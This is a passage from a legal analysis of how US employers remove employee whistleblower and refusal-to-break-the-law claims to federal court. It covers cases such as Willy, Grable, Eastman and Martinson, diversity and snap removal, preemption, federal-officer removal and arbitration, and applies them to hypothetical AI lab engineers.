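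Coastal also argued that *Merrell Dow* did not help Willy, because the environmental statutes, unlike the drug statute in that case, gave whistleblowers a remedy. Garwood answered that Willy had not sued under those whistleblower provisions, which allowed only a complaint to the Secretary of Labor. A federal district court could not have heard a claim under them, so Coastal could not use them to remove the case to federal court.

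Garwood added that the federal issues were "collateral". The Texas tort protects an employee who refuses to break either state or federal law. Some of the hardest questions in the case were about Texas law, such as whether a lawyer may sue his own client for firing him. If Coastal won on those, no court would reach the federal statutes.

*Grable* later weakened one part of this reasoning, since the lack of a federal right of action no longer rules out federal jurisdiction by itself. It did not change the rule on alternative grounds, so an employee who wants to stay in state court can still usually do so by citing a state law that obeying the order would also have broken.

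### What the fight over the forum cost Willy

The federal judge had ordered Willy and his lawyer to pay $22,625 of Coastal's legal fees as a penalty for their filings, which included 1,200 pages of unindexed documents and a citation to a nonexistent rule of evidence. The judge later reduced the sum to $19,307. Willy argued that a court with no jurisdiction over his case could not punish him for his conduct in it. In 1992 the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that a court without jurisdiction must stop deciding the dispute, but that the penalty had nothing to do with who was right about the dismissal. An employee whose case an employer has wrongly removed to federal court must therefore follow that court's rules while the case is there.

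Back in state court, a jury awarded Willy $267,283 in actual damages and $232,717 in punitive damages. The trial judge added $412,758 in interest but later removed it at Coastal's request. The Texas Court of Appeals overturned the whole award. It accepted that a company lawyer may bring a *Sabine Pilot* claim, but only if he can prove it without revealing his client's confidences. It also ruled that the Belcher report was privileged. The Texas Supreme Court heard argument in December 1997, according to the transcript in Texas Courts' *Willy v. Coastal States* (1998), and turned Willy down the following year.

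Willy had also complained to the Labor Department within a month of his dismissal. A department administrative judge recommended $977,513 in damages, but in 2004 the department's review board dismissed the complaint, again because of privilege. The Fifth Circuit set that decision aside. In *Willy v. Administrative Review Bd*, Judge Wiener (2005) held that privilege does not automatically exclude such documents when a lawyer brings a federal whistleblower claim before an administrative judge. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Whistleblower Decisions* (2008) records that the department approved a settlement on 20 March 2007, more than 22 years after Coastal fired him.

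The parties spent most of those years disputing privilege, a problem few engineers will have. But the removal alone led to three remand motions, two appeals and a Supreme Court case, none of which concerned why Coastal had fired him. The choice of forum also affected his evidence, because the Texas courts excluded a report he could have used in the federal proceeding.

### Nuclear safety and stolen trade secrets

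In 1989 a federal judge in Texas rejected an employer's argument for removal even in a case about nuclear safety, which federal law controls almost completely. Employers had already made that argument in California, in *Stokes v. Bechtel North American Power Corp* (N.D. Cal. 1985). The Texas case concerned Garg, a quality assurance engineer for a subcontractor on the South Texas Nuclear Project. He told his supervisor that the project was violating engineering codes and Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules. The company transferred him two days later and eventually dismissed him. He brought a *Sabine Pilot* claim, and the company removed it to federal court, arguing that federal nuclear law had displaced it.

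Judge Gibson (1989), in *Garg v. Narron*, sent the case back to state court. The removal seemed to be five days late, but he chose to rely on *Willy* instead. Employees could then only complain to the Labor Department under the federal nuclear whistleblower statute, and the Texas tort did not depend on whether the law at issue concerned nuclear safety. Gibson also found that the federal statute did not cover Garg's claim because he had complained only inside the company. Congress rejected that reading in 1992, as Wiener noted, so this part of the decision is out of date. Garg might well have lost under *Sabine Pilot* because he had reported violations rather than refused an order, but that was for a Texas court to decide.

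In *Long v. Bando*, the employee stayed out of federal court even though every law he named was a federal criminal statute. A competitor, Gates Rubber, had sued Bando in 1992 for taking its trade secrets. In 1995 Craig Long told Bando's vice-president that he had seen him and the company's president carrying "stuff" to the rubbish skips just before Gates inspected the premises. Bando gave Long poor reviews, suspended him, and dismissed him in 1996. Bando said he had falsified a production schedule, while Long said he was dismissed for refusing to go along with a cover-up. He sued in Kentucky, and Bando removed the case to federal court because it included two federal claims. Long then amended his public-policy claim to cite four federal criminal statutes, including those on perjury and stolen goods.

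Once the two federal claims were no longer in the case, the judge sent the public-policy claim back to Kentucky state court. Bando appealed, arguing that Long relied entirely on federal statutes, so no court could decide his claim without interpreting them. In *Long v. Bando Mfg of Amer*, Judge Moore (2000) disagreed. Long's first complaint had referred to the public policy against retaliatory discharge, which could mean Kentucky's whistleblower statute, and his amendment introduced the federal crimes as "other" policies of Kentucky and the United States. This general wording was enough to give him an alternative ground in state law. Judge Wellford agreed with the result, but for the simpler reason that none of the four federal statutes gave Long a right to sue.

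### *Eastman*: a claim based only on federal law

*Willy* and *Long* left open how courts should treat an employee who can point only to federal law, because both employees could also point to state law. John Eastman, a metallurgist at an Ohio company called Marine Mechanical that made parts for the nuclear reactors on US Navy vessels, was in that position. He said the company demoted him in 2000 after he refused to test a part in a way he believed would give inaccurate results. In 2001 he wrote memos alleging substandard fasteners, faulty testing and work by an uncertified welder. The company decided that his allegations were unfounded and fired him.

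Eastman brought a public-policy claim in an Ohio court. His complaint cited only two federal statutes as sources of the policy, both of which punish false claims for payment from the government. Marine Mechanical removed the case to federal court. Eastman quickly amended his complaint to add Ohio statutes and asked for a remand. The judge refused with the single word "denied". A year later he refused again, then ruled for the company without a trial.

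The Sixth Circuit threw out that judgment in *Eastman v. Marine Mechanical Corporation* (2006). Judge David Lawson ignored the amendment because the court's rule was to judge jurisdiction on the complaint as it stood at removal. He therefore had to decide whether a refusal or whistleblower claim based on federal law alone passes the *Grable* test, which the Supreme Court had set out eight months earlier.

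*Lawson* held that a state claim based on federal law did not belong in federal court. Nobody disputed what the two federal statutes meant, since the company agreed that contractors must not defraud the government and that employers should not punish employees who expose fraud. Congress had also given individuals no ordinary right to sue under them. People can bring fraud claims on the government's behalf, and employees who do so are protected, only if they follow the statute's procedures. On this point, *Lawson* relied on *Campbell v. Aerospace Corp* (1997), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to let employees who bypassed those procedures use a state public-policy claim as a "back door" into federal court.

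He gave still more weight to the balance between state and federal courts. Employment disputes are common, and he thought state courts handled most of them. He reasoned that a great many could move to federal court if citing a federal statute as the source of public policy were enough for jurisdiction. The case was therefore much closer to *Merrell Dow* than to *Grable*.

This reasoning is persuasive, though Lawson treated the dispute over federal law as narrower than it might have been. Eastman and the company agreed on what the statutes meant but disagreed about whether anyone had made a false claim. In *Gunn*, the Supreme Court accepted that a disagreement over how federal law applies can satisfy the second part of the test. Eastman's claim also failed the fourth part, so the decision does not depend on this point.

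Marine Mechanical gained nothing from removing the case. After more than three years, it lost its victory and had to start again in Ohio state court. Under current law, Eastman could probably have returned there sooner. *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025) held that jurisdiction after removal depends on the amended complaint, so an employee who adds a state-law ground should now be able to return to state court. Employees had tried this tactic before 2025. In *Kolpinski v. Rushford Center, Inc.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, an employer removed a retaliation claim on the ground that it raised a substantial federal question, and the employee then amended the claim to rely only on the state constitution.

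### *Martinson*: could a state enlarge federal jurisdiction?

Nicole Martinson managed enrolment for a Minnesota organisation that ran Head Start, a federally funded programme that prepares young children from poor families for school. She alleged that her supervisor told her to re-enrol children from families above the poverty line while eligible families were on the waiting list. She believed a federal regulation forbade this, so she refused and reported it to the executive director and later to a board member. The organisation dismissed her for poor performance. She sued under the part of Minnesota's whistleblower statute that protects reports of a violation of "any federal or state law", and her employer removed the case to federal court.

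In *Martinson v. Mahube-Otwa Cmty. Action P'ship, Inc* (2019), Judge Tostrud sent the case back to state court. He assumed that Martinson's claim might necessarily raise a disputed federal issue, but found that the issue was not substantial. No federal agency had acted, and hardly any other cases would depend on the federal regulation at issue. Even if Martinson was right about what the regulation meant, a court would still have to decide what she had reported and why the organisation dismissed her.

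Tostrud then made an argument that earlier courts had not developed. State legislatures decide what a plaintiff must prove under state law, and they often let a plaintiff prove it by showing a violation of federal law. If every such provision gave federal courts jurisdiction, a state could expand that jurisdiction by passing a statute, but the Constitution lets Congress decide which cases the lower federal courts hear. Tostrud also saw no clear limit. If a Head Start regulation were enough for federal jurisdiction, rules on air travel or medical devices might be too.

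The argument applies to AI labs because California Labor Code section 1102.5 covers violations of any federal statute or regulation. But it cannot hold in every case. In Grable, Michigan property law made a federal notice rule part of the claim, and the Supreme Court still allowed removal to federal court. The better reading is that a general clause in a state statute cannot by itself give federal courts jurisdiction, though a particular dispute under that clause might.

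Other district courts have reached the same result:

- In California, a federal judge found no jurisdiction over a section 1102.5 claim in *Garcia v. Merchants Bank* (2017), which Tostrud cites.
- The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California remanded a 2008 suit by a casino's chief operating officer whose public-policy claim relied only on federal securities rules.
- In the *Order Granting Motion to Remand* in a 2015 California case, the employee, Schoenfeld, relied on a federal tax-credit programme. The judge distinguished *Grable* because nobody disputed what the programme required. Whether the programme could supply a public policy at all was a question of state law.
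- In Florida, an employer argued that a whistleblower claim arose under patent and trademark law, as Judge Steele (2014), in *Bonnafant v. Chico's FAS, Inc*, recorded. That removal failed too.
- A federal judge in Missouri found that an employer had not justified removal where a worker's wrongful-discharge claim referred to a federal statute.

### Decisions the other way

Employers had a better chance of removing these cases to federal court before these rulings accumulated. The law review article *Begging the Federal Question* (1996) said that an employer might be entitled to remove a discharge claim if the employee relied on a policy in a federal statute. Employers still try to remove such claims. In 2021 the manufacturer Silgan argued in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey that an employee's state whistleblower claims met all four parts of the *Grable* test.

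Some employers have kept these cases in federal court. In *Harrison v. Health Network Laboratories Limited Partnership*, Judge Schmehl (2017) refused to remand a complaint whose only claim was under Pennsylvania's Whistleblower Law. In *Patterson v. Bryan Cnty*, a Georgia case, Judge Baker (2024) kept a fire department employee's suit in federal court. Neither decision binds other judges, and *Patterson* is a poor guide to refusal claims because the employee made many complaints about how a public employer had reduced her authority and added to her duties.

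The most instructive exception involved Andrea Tantaros, a former Fox News presenter, who asked a New York state court to declare that a state law barred the arbitration of her sexual harassment claim. That law applied "except where inconsistent with federal law". In 2021 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld a judge's refusal to send the case back to state court. Because of that clause, she had to show that federal arbitration law allowed New York's ban in order to win. This was an almost pure question of law, and the answer would affect every employee who relied on the same statute.

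*Tantaros* shows that an employee's state-law claim can pass the test when it depends on a contested reading of federal law. It also qualifies Tostrud's argument, since New York's wording helped bring the case into federal court. But the decision has had limited effect. When a steakhouse relied on it to remove an employee's discrimination and retaliation suit, the judge sent the case back to state court, according to Pospis Law's *Hostile Work Environment Case Against Nusret New York Remanded to State Court* (2022). The employee's claims did not depend on arbitration law, which the restaurant raised only as a defense.

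### Why so few appeals courts have ruled

Under 28 U.S.C. 1447(d), nobody may appeal a remand order based on a lack of jurisdiction, even if the judge was plainly wrong. Congress has made exceptions for certain civil rights cases and for suits against federal officers, but neither helps a private lab. The employer in *Martinson*, for example, could not ask a higher court to review how Tostrud had applied *Grable*.

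A judge's refusal to remand can normally be appealed only after the case is over. *Willy* and *Eastman* reached appeals courts this way, each after the employee had lost. *Long* took a less common route. Long's original complaint contained federal claims, so Bando had removed it properly. When those claims dropped out, the judge could either keep the rest of the case or send it back. Moore explained that the ban on appealing remands does not cover a remand of that kind.

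Appeals courts therefore see few of these disputes, and mostly those that a district judge kept in federal court. District judges decide the rest, and their rulings do not bind one another, so *Harrison* and *Martinson* can both stand. The rule also slows change in the law, because if a district judge wrongly remanded a refusal claim, no appeals court could use that case to hold that the claim belonged in federal court.

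### The false-statement example under the *Grable* test

Suppose the San Francisco engineer who refused to sign the false safety statement sues in state court, and the lab removes the case.

Whether her claim necessarily raises a federal issue depends on which laws her complaint names. Under section 1102.5(c), she must name the law that signing the statement would have violated. If she names only 18 U.S.C. 1001, she cannot win without showing that signing would have been a federal crime. If she can also name a state law, the lab's argument fails. She might be able to name SB 53's ban on materially false statements, if the safety test concerned a catastrophic risk.

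The employee should give a state-law ground for each of her claims, since one federal claim could bring the others into federal court. Her disclosure claim under subdivision (b) is less likely to be removed than her refusal claim, because a court can often decide whether she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation without settling what the federal statute means. California's strict rule for refusal claims makes them harder to win and slightly easier to remove.

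Under the second part of the test, the two sides must actually dispute the federal issue. They would if the lab argued that the statement was true or did not matter to the agency, but not if its only defence was that it fired her for missing deadlines.

The lab would almost certainly lose on substantiality. Section 1001 clearly forbids lying to a federal agency, so the parties would argue about one test, one document and one manager's motives, and the result would matter little to anyone else. The lab could cite the government's strong interest in hearing the truth about dangerous models, but prosecutors can enforce section 1001 whatever a state jury decides. The Sixth Circuit also found no substantial federal question in *Eastman*, even though the alleged fraud concerned reactor parts for the Navy.

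The balance between federal and state courts also weighs against federal jurisdiction, because Section 1001 gives her no right to sue and dismissal claims are common. California is in the Ninth Circuit, so *Campbell* binds the federal judge who would hear her motion to remand. A lab that removed this case should expect the judge to send it back to state court.

### The strongest case for federal jurisdiction

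Different facts could improve the lab's chances. Suppose a federal agency adopts a rule that requires AI labs to report failed safety tests but doesn't make clear whether tests of unreleased models count. A manager orders an engineer to leave a failed test of an unreleased model out of the report. She refuses, and the lab fires her. She sues under section 1102.5(c), citing only the federal rule. The lab admits that it fired her for refusing but argues that the rule does not cover unreleased models.

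Her claim now depends on a single question of law, so the first two parts of the test are easy to meet. The third is a much closer call than in *Martinson*, because the facts are no longer disputed and the answer would affect every lab. But the government's own stake is still small, since the agency has taken no action against anyone. A judge might also follow *Gunn* and reason that if the question matters, a federal court will soon answer it in a case between the agency and a lab.

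The case for federal jurisdiction is stronger if the parties dispute whether the agency had the power to act. Suppose the agency orders this particular lab to hand over its test results, and the lab tells the engineer to withhold them because it considers the order invalid. If she refuses to withhold them and sues, a state judge may have to decide whether a federal agency acted lawfully. In *Smith*, about federal bonds, and *Grable*, about a tax sale, the Supreme Court allowed federal jurisdiction over state-law claims that raised similar questions.

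The fourth part would remain the main obstacle. The lab could argue that very few dismissals depend on the validity of a federal order, so a ruling in its favour would bring few other cases into federal court. The engineer could answer that *Merrell Dow* refused to let jurisdiction depend on how novel a question is, and that judges resolve doubts about removal in favour of remand. A dispute over the meaning of the rule would probably still go back to state court, but one over the validity of an agency's order might stay in federal court.

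Even then, the engineer could probably defeat the removal by naming a state law that the same act would break. The lab would also have to admit that it fired her for refusing, which employers almost never do, because disputing the reason for the dismissal is usually their best defence.

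## What other routes lead into federal court, and can arbitration close them all?

The lab that fired the San Francisco engineer probably could not move her case to federal court by citing the federal crime she refused to commit. It might still be able to move it because of where she lives, a federal claim she adds, the benefits she says she lost, or the lab's work for the government. If she signed an arbitration clause, though, her claim may never be heard in state or federal court.

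### Citizens of different states

Diversity jurisdiction requires that the parties be citizens of different states and that more than $75,000 be at stake, not counting interest and costs. A lab engineer's lost salary and equity will usually be well above that amount. If her complaint names no figure, the lab can give a plausible estimate in its notice of removal and must produce evidence only if she contests it.

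Diversity jurisdiction requires that no plaintiff be a citizen of the same state as any defendant. A person is a citizen of the state where she lives and intends to stay, so an engineer who spends six months in a New York office and plans to return to Oakland is still a California citizen. A New York engineer could block diversity by also suing her New York manager, but only if the law gives her a plausible claim against him. In California, the public-policy tort can be brought only against the employer, so a federal judge would disregard a manager she added to that claim.

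In *Hertz v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a corporation's principal place of business is its "nerve center", the place where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. That is normally the headquarters, unless that office is only used for board meetings. Two California employees had sued Hertz in state court over unpaid wages, and the company moved the case to federal court, saying it was based in New Jersey. The lower courts compared how much business Hertz did in each state and concluded that it was based in California. The Supreme Court rejected that method, partly because California is so populous that many national retailers would count as based there.

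Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed for its planned sale of shares, describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation with its principal offices in San Francisco. OpenAI's main company has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since October 2025 and also has its headquarters in San Francisco. Both are therefore citizens of Delaware and California, however many people they employ elsewhere. Google and Meta also run their businesses from California, and Microsoft and Amazon run theirs from Washington.

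A limited liability company (LLC), by contrast, has the citizenship of every one of its members, meaning its owners, regardless of where it was formed or has its offices. If a member is itself an LLC, courts look at that company's members too. This matters because the employer named in an offer letter may be a subsidiary. Google LLC, for example, belongs to a holding corporation based in California, so it has the same citizenship as a California company. But an AI start-up organised as an LLC with even one New York investor among its members would be a citizen of New York, and an engineer from New York could not sue it under diversity jurisdiction.

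### Three employees, one San Francisco lab

Take a lab incorporated in Delaware with its headquarters in San Francisco, and suppose it dismisses three engineers for refusing the same order.

If an employee lives in San Francisco and sues her lab in California, there is no diversity jurisdiction because she and the lab are both citizens of California. Moving the suit to another state's courts would not change this.

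Her colleague lives in Brooklyn, works in the lab's New York office, and sues in a New York state court under section 740, New York's whistleblower statute. The lab's conduct and the law it broke are the same as in the first case, but she is a New Yorker and the lab is not, so the lab can remove the case to federal court. The federal judge will still apply section 740.

The third engineer also lives in Brooklyn but sues in San Francisco. The two sides are still citizens of different states, but under 28 U.S.C. 1441(b)(2) a defendant cannot use diversity to remove a case from the courts of its own state. Congress created diversity jurisdiction largely to protect outsiders from local bias, which a San Francisco company has little reason to fear in San Francisco. The engineer can therefore choose a state forum by suing in the lab's home state. But if she did all her work in New York, a California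 judge might well apply New York law to her dismissal. That would not necessarily hurt her, since section 740 gives more protection than section 1102.5(c) to an employee who was mistaken about the law.

A foreign citizen can use diversity jurisdiction against a US company unless she is a permanent resident living in a state of which the company is a citizen. A British engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa could therefore bring her state-law claim against a California company in federal court, while an American colleague living in California could not. If she sued in California state court instead, the home-state bar would stop the company from removing the case on diversity grounds, as it would for the New Yorker.

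### Snap removal

The home-state bar applies only if a defendant from the state has been "properly joined and served". Some companies therefore watch for new lawsuits and remove them to federal court before anyone has delivered the papers, a tactic called snap removal.

A recent example is the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jerry Anderson v. Atrium Medical Corp., et al* (2026). Anderson, a Californian, sued three companies in a New Hampshire court, one of them a New Hampshire citizen. Another defendant removed the case to federal court before Anderson had served the New Hampshire company. He argued that Congress added the words about service in 1948 to stop plaintiffs from naming sham defendants, and that it was absurd to let a company escape the bar on removal by acting before service. Judge Barbadoro refused to send the case back. He thought the text was plain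 and the result rational, because a rule tied to service is easier to apply than one that asks whether the plaintiff really meant to pursue the local defendant.

Barbadoro followed the appeals courts for the Second, Third and Fifth Circuits. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a snap removal in 2014, according to Faegre Drinker's *Snap Removal*, a list of rulings by court. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in California, has not settled the question. In *Casola v. Dexcom* (2024), it rejected only what Benesch's *Ninth Circuit Shuts Down “Super” Snap Removals* (2024) calls "super" snap removal, in which a company removes a case after the plaintiff submits the complaint electronically but before the state court officially files it. California's federal trial judges disagree about ordinary snap removal, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Avoiding removal in the Ninth Circuit after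 Mayes*.

Anderson's reading fits the purpose of the bar better. The literal reading lets a company avoid the bar by monitoring court dockets, which has nothing to do with local bias. But the statute's wording is hard to read any other way, and Congress could easily change it. For now, the New Yorker who sues in San Francisco should have someone ready to serve the lab as soon as the court issues the summons. Her San Franciscan colleague doesn't face this risk, because snap removal avoids only the home-state bar and cannot create diversity between the colleague and the lab.

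### Adding a federal claim

Suppose the San Francisco engineer also believes that the lab treated her worse because she is a woman, and adds a claim under federal discrimination law. The lab can then remove the case to federal court, which can also hear her state claims if they are part of the same dispute. This power is called supplemental jurisdiction (28 U.S.C. 1367). It also allows a Californian to file her state-law claim against a California lab in federal court herself, if she has a genuine federal claim arising from the same events.

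Until 2025, an employee who regretted adding a federal claim often could not get back to state court by dropping it. *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* changed that. Two buyers of prescription-only dog food sued its maker in a Missouri court, alleging that the company required prescriptions only so it could charge more. They relied on Missouri consumer and antitrust law and on the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. As FBT Gibbons' *All State Law Bark, No Federal Court Bite* recounts, the company removed the case to federal court, and the buyers then deleted every reference to the federal statute. The trial judge kept the case anyway. Most appeals courts would have approved, relying on a remark in a 2007 Supreme Court footnote that such an amendment generally does not defeat jurisdiction.

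The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for the buyers. Justice Kagan reasoned that jurisdiction depends on the current complaint, and that once the federal claims are gone, the state claims are "supplemental to nothing", so the judge has no discretion to keep them. But if the court itself dismisses the federal claim and the plaintiff has not amended the complaint, the judge may keep the state claims or return them to state court, as the judge did in *Long v. Bando*.

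So the engineer can undo the removal only by giving up the discrimination claim. If she revives it in state court, the lab can remove the case again. She also has to act early, because a plaintiff may usually amend once without permission within 21 days of the defendant's answer, and after that needs the lab's consent or the judge's permission. FBT Gibbons advises companies to ask for short deadlines on amendments and to check whether any remaining state claim passes the *Grable* test. The decision does not help the Brooklyn engineer who sued in New York. She cannot undo a diversity removal by later lowering her demand to $75,000, because courts fix the amount at stake as of the date of removal.

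### Complete preemption

Preemption is normally only a defence, so it does not make a case removable. If Congress overrode SB 53, a lab could argue in state court that the engineer's claim had lost its legal basis, but it could not move the case to federal court on that ground alone.

The exception is complete preemption, in which a federal statute displaces state law on a subject so thoroughly that courts treat a state claim on that subject as a federal claim from the start, whatever the plaintiff called it. The Supreme Court has found only three such statutes, which govern contracts between employers and unions, employee benefit plans, and the interest that national banks charge.

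Union contracts seldom matter at AI labs because few engineers there have one. Even an engineer who did would probably stay in state court because of *Lingle v. Norge* (1988). Jonna Lingle, who worked under a union contract in Illinois, said her employer fired her for claiming compensation for an injury at work. The company removed her state retaliation claim to federal court, arguing that the contract already forbade dismissal without just cause. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a court could decide why the company fired her without interpreting the contract. A refusal claim also depends on why the employer fired the worker.

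Under *Aetna v. Davila* (2004), the benefits statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), completely preempts a state claim if the plaintiff could have brought it under ERISA's own provisions on lawsuits and no legal duty independent of ERISA is involved. ERISA does not completely preempt an ordinary refusal claim, because the employer's duty not to punish the refusal comes from state law, not a benefit plan.

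The motive for a dismissal can affect whether the case belongs in federal court. In *Ingersoll-Rand v. McClendon* (1990), an employee dismissed shortly before his pension was due to vest sued under Texas's common law of wrongful discharge, claiming that the company had fired him to avoid paying into the fund. The Supreme Court held that ERISA displaced the claim because it forbids that kind of dismissal and provides a federal remedy.

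Lab employees often have most of their wealth in unvested equity, but a claim that the lab fired someone just before a vesting date usually falls outside ERISA's pension rules. Those rules cover plans that provide retirement income or defer pay until the job ends or later. Stock options and share grants that vest during employment are normally a form of bonus, and the Labor Department's regulations exclude bonuses unless the employer systematically defers them until people leave. A dispute like the one over OpenAI's exit agreement, in which former staff feared losing vested equity, would therefore normally fall under state contract law.

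Anthropic's *Form 5500* (2025), an annual report that ERISA requires, covers a 401(k) retirement savings plan that began in January 2022. A lab could remove a case to federal court if an engineer alleged that it had dismissed her to stop its contributions to such a plan from vesting. It ordinarily could not if she alleged that it had dismissed her for refusing an order and merely counted the lost contributions among her damages. A single lump sum of severance pay usually falls outside ERISA because the employer needs no continuing scheme to pay it, but a company-wide programme that keeps up former employees' health cover for months may fall within it. A plaintiff who wants to stay in state court can lower the risk of removal by keeping the reason for her dismissal separate from her list of losses in the complaint.

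### Labs working for the government

Under 28 U.S.C. 1442(a)(1), federal officers can remove state suits over their official acts, and so can private parties "acting under" them. Congress passed the earliest version in 1833, after South Carolina began prosecuting customs officials for enforcing federal law. The large advantage of this route over the others, for a lab with a defence contract, is that the federal issue can come from the lab's own legal defence, so the engineer cannot keep the case in state court by relying only on state law. The lab could also appeal if the judge sent the case back, because federal law usually bars such appeals but allows them for removals under this section.

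The Supreme Court made part of the test easier to meet in *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026). Louisiana parishes had brought 42 suits against oil companies over coastal damage, some of it dating from the Second World War. During the war, Chevron's predecessor refined aviation fuel for the military, using much of the crude oil it pumped from one disputed field. The lower courts sent the case back to state court because the refining contract did not specify how the company should get its crude.

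Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, set out three requirements:

1. The defendant is a federal officer or agency, or was acting under one.
2. The suit is "for or relating to" an act under federal authority.
3. The defendant has a colorable federal defence, meaning one that is at least plausible.

Only the second was in dispute. Thomas held that the connection may be indirect. The government need not have ordered or caused the conduct, so long as the link is not "tenuous, remote, or peripheral". Chevron met that standard because the lawsuit challenged methods that had let the company produce more crude oil, some of it for its own refinery. Justice Jackson agreed with the result but would have required a causal link. In her view, Congress added the words "or relating to" in 2011 only to make clear that officers could remove demands for evidence made before a lawsuit begins.

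The majority's reading could matter to a lab that does federal work. Suppose the Defense Department hires a lab to adapt a model for military use, and an engineer refuses to disable a safeguard because she thinks the result would break a federal statute. Her suit would relate closely to the federal work, even if the contract never mentioned the safeguard. A suit over work on the lab's consumer chatbot would be too remote, even if the same underlying model also served the military.

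The other two requirements would be harder for the lab to meet. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that Chevron had acted under a federal officer, because nobody disputed it. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Court held that a company must be helping to carry out the government's own tasks, and that obeying detailed regulation is not enough. A lab that designs a weapons system to order could probably show this, but one that sells an agency the same subscription it sells everyone else probably could not.

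The lab also needs a federal defence to the dismissal itself, and saying that it fired the employee for missing deadlines is not one. It would have a better argument if the government had withdrawn her security clearance, or if the contract required the exact design she refused to build. In most refusal cases the lab would have no comparable argument, so this route is likely to remain rare even after *Chevron*.

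Labs also differ in their relationships with the federal government. Anthropic reported in its share-offering documents that the administration had moved to restrict its government business after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Financial Express, *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, 2026). A court ruled largely for the company in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would have to point to particular federal work connected with the dismissal, which a competitor with a large military contract could do more easily.

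### How arbitration takes the case out of court

An arbitration clause is a promise to take disputes to a private decision-maker. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes such promises enforceable in most employment contracts, in state courts as well as federal ones. If the San Francisco engineer signed one and sues anyway, the dispute will usually go as follows:

1. The lab asks the state court to enforce the clause.
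2. The judge decides whether she agreed to it and whether it is too unfair to enforce. Some contracts leave even the second question to the arbitrator.
3. If the clause is valid, the judge pauses the lawsuit and the arbitrator hears the claim, usually in private and always without a jury.
4. The winner can ask a court to confirm the award, which makes it enforceable as a judgment. The loser can ask a court to set it aside, but only on narrow grounds such as fraud, bias or a refusal to hear important evidence.

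Step 4 matters most in a refusal case, which can depend on a fine point about what a statute forbids. Nejadian lost his jury award because an appeals court disagreed with the trial judge about the law. If an arbitrator wrongly decides that an order was lawful, the engineer usually cannot appeal.

An employee bound by an arbitration clause keeps some protection. Since *Armendariz* (2000), California courts have refused to enforce an arbitration clause imposed by an employer on claims under statutes such as section 1102.5 unless it provides a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence, a written decision and every remedy a court could award. The employer must also pay the costs that arbitration adds. In 2019 California tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of a job, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode the ban. Congress can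 therefore exempt AI whistleblowers from arbitration, as S. 1792 would, but a state legislature cannot simply do the same.

### Which court hears a dispute about the award?

Although the Arbitration Act is a federal statute, it does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction. The leading case on the consequences is *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022, opinion on FindLaw). Denise Badgerow, a financial adviser in Louisiana, had to arbitrate her claim that her firm dismissed her in violation of federal and state law. She lost and asked a Louisiana court to set the award aside for fraud. Her former bosses removed the case to federal court, where the judge found jurisdiction by looking through her request to the original employment dispute, which included a federal claim.

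The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Kagan explained that, under the Act, courts look through to the underlying dispute only when someone asks them to order an arbitration. A request to confirm an award or set it aside needs its own basis for federal jurisdiction. Such a request concerns a contractual settlement of the dispute, which is normally a matter of state law, and Badgerow and her opponents came from the same state, so there was no diversity jurisdiction either. Justice Breyer objected that a federal court might now order an arbitration and then have no power to review the result.

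In May 2026 the Court removed much of that difficulty. Jules, a former employee of the Chateau Marmont hotel in Los Angeles, sued in a federal court in New York, claiming that his dismissal violated federal and California law. The judge paused the suit for arbitration, and the arbitrator ruled against him. Jules then argued that under *Badgerow* the judge could no longer confirm the award. The Court rejected this argument 9–0. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Clarifies Federal Jurisdiction to Enforce Arbitration Awards* explains that the case had been properly in federal court from the beginning, and that pausing it did not end the court's power over it.

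Which court handles a fight over an arbitration award depends on how the dispute began. If the San Francisco engineer has only California claims and goes to arbitration, the fight belongs in state court. If she first sues in federal court with a genuine federal claim, that court can supervise the case to the end. Paul, Weiss notes that a party might file early for this reason, although it may lose its right to arbitrate by doing so. That risk matters little to an employee who never wanted arbitration.

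### What the labs' clauses leave open

Little is publicly known about what arbitration terms, if any, OpenAI and Anthropic ask their employees to sign. Google stopped requiring its own employees to arbitrate in 2019, after thousands had walked out over its handling of sexual harassment. Its US employees include those at Google DeepMind. The change did not bind the outside firms that supply Google with contract workers. An engineer at any lab may find different arbitration clauses in her offer letter, any separate dispute agreement and the terms of her equity grant, so it is worth checking all three.

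Even a broad arbitration clause cannot keep every claim out of court. Since 2022, a federal statute has let an employee who alleges sexual harassment or assault refuse arbitration, and many judges have applied it to her whole case, not just the harassment claim. An engineer with a plausible harassment or assault claim might keep her refusal claim in court too. Congress has also barred compulsory arbitration of retaliation claims under the main whistleblower statute for public companies.

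An arbitration clause also binds only those who agreed to it. In 2023 a California appeals court held that Uber and Lyft could not use their drivers' arbitration agreements to stop the state's attorney general and labor commissioner from suing over how the companies treated them. The same reasoning would let the state sue a lab for retaliation, even if the engineer had to arbitrate her own claim.

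## Which federal whistleblower laws already cover some AI lab staff?

An employee with a claim under a federal statute can usually take it to federal court without passing the *Grable* test or living in a different state from the lab. Several statutes give private employees such a claim, but Congress wrote them mainly to address fraud on investors and the government. Whether they cover an AI lab employee therefore depends on what the employee reported and on whether the lab's shares trade publicly or the government buys from it.

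### Fraud on investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies (18 U.S.C. 1514A). It protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule or of federal law on shareholder fraud. She can report to a federal agency, Congress, her supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate.

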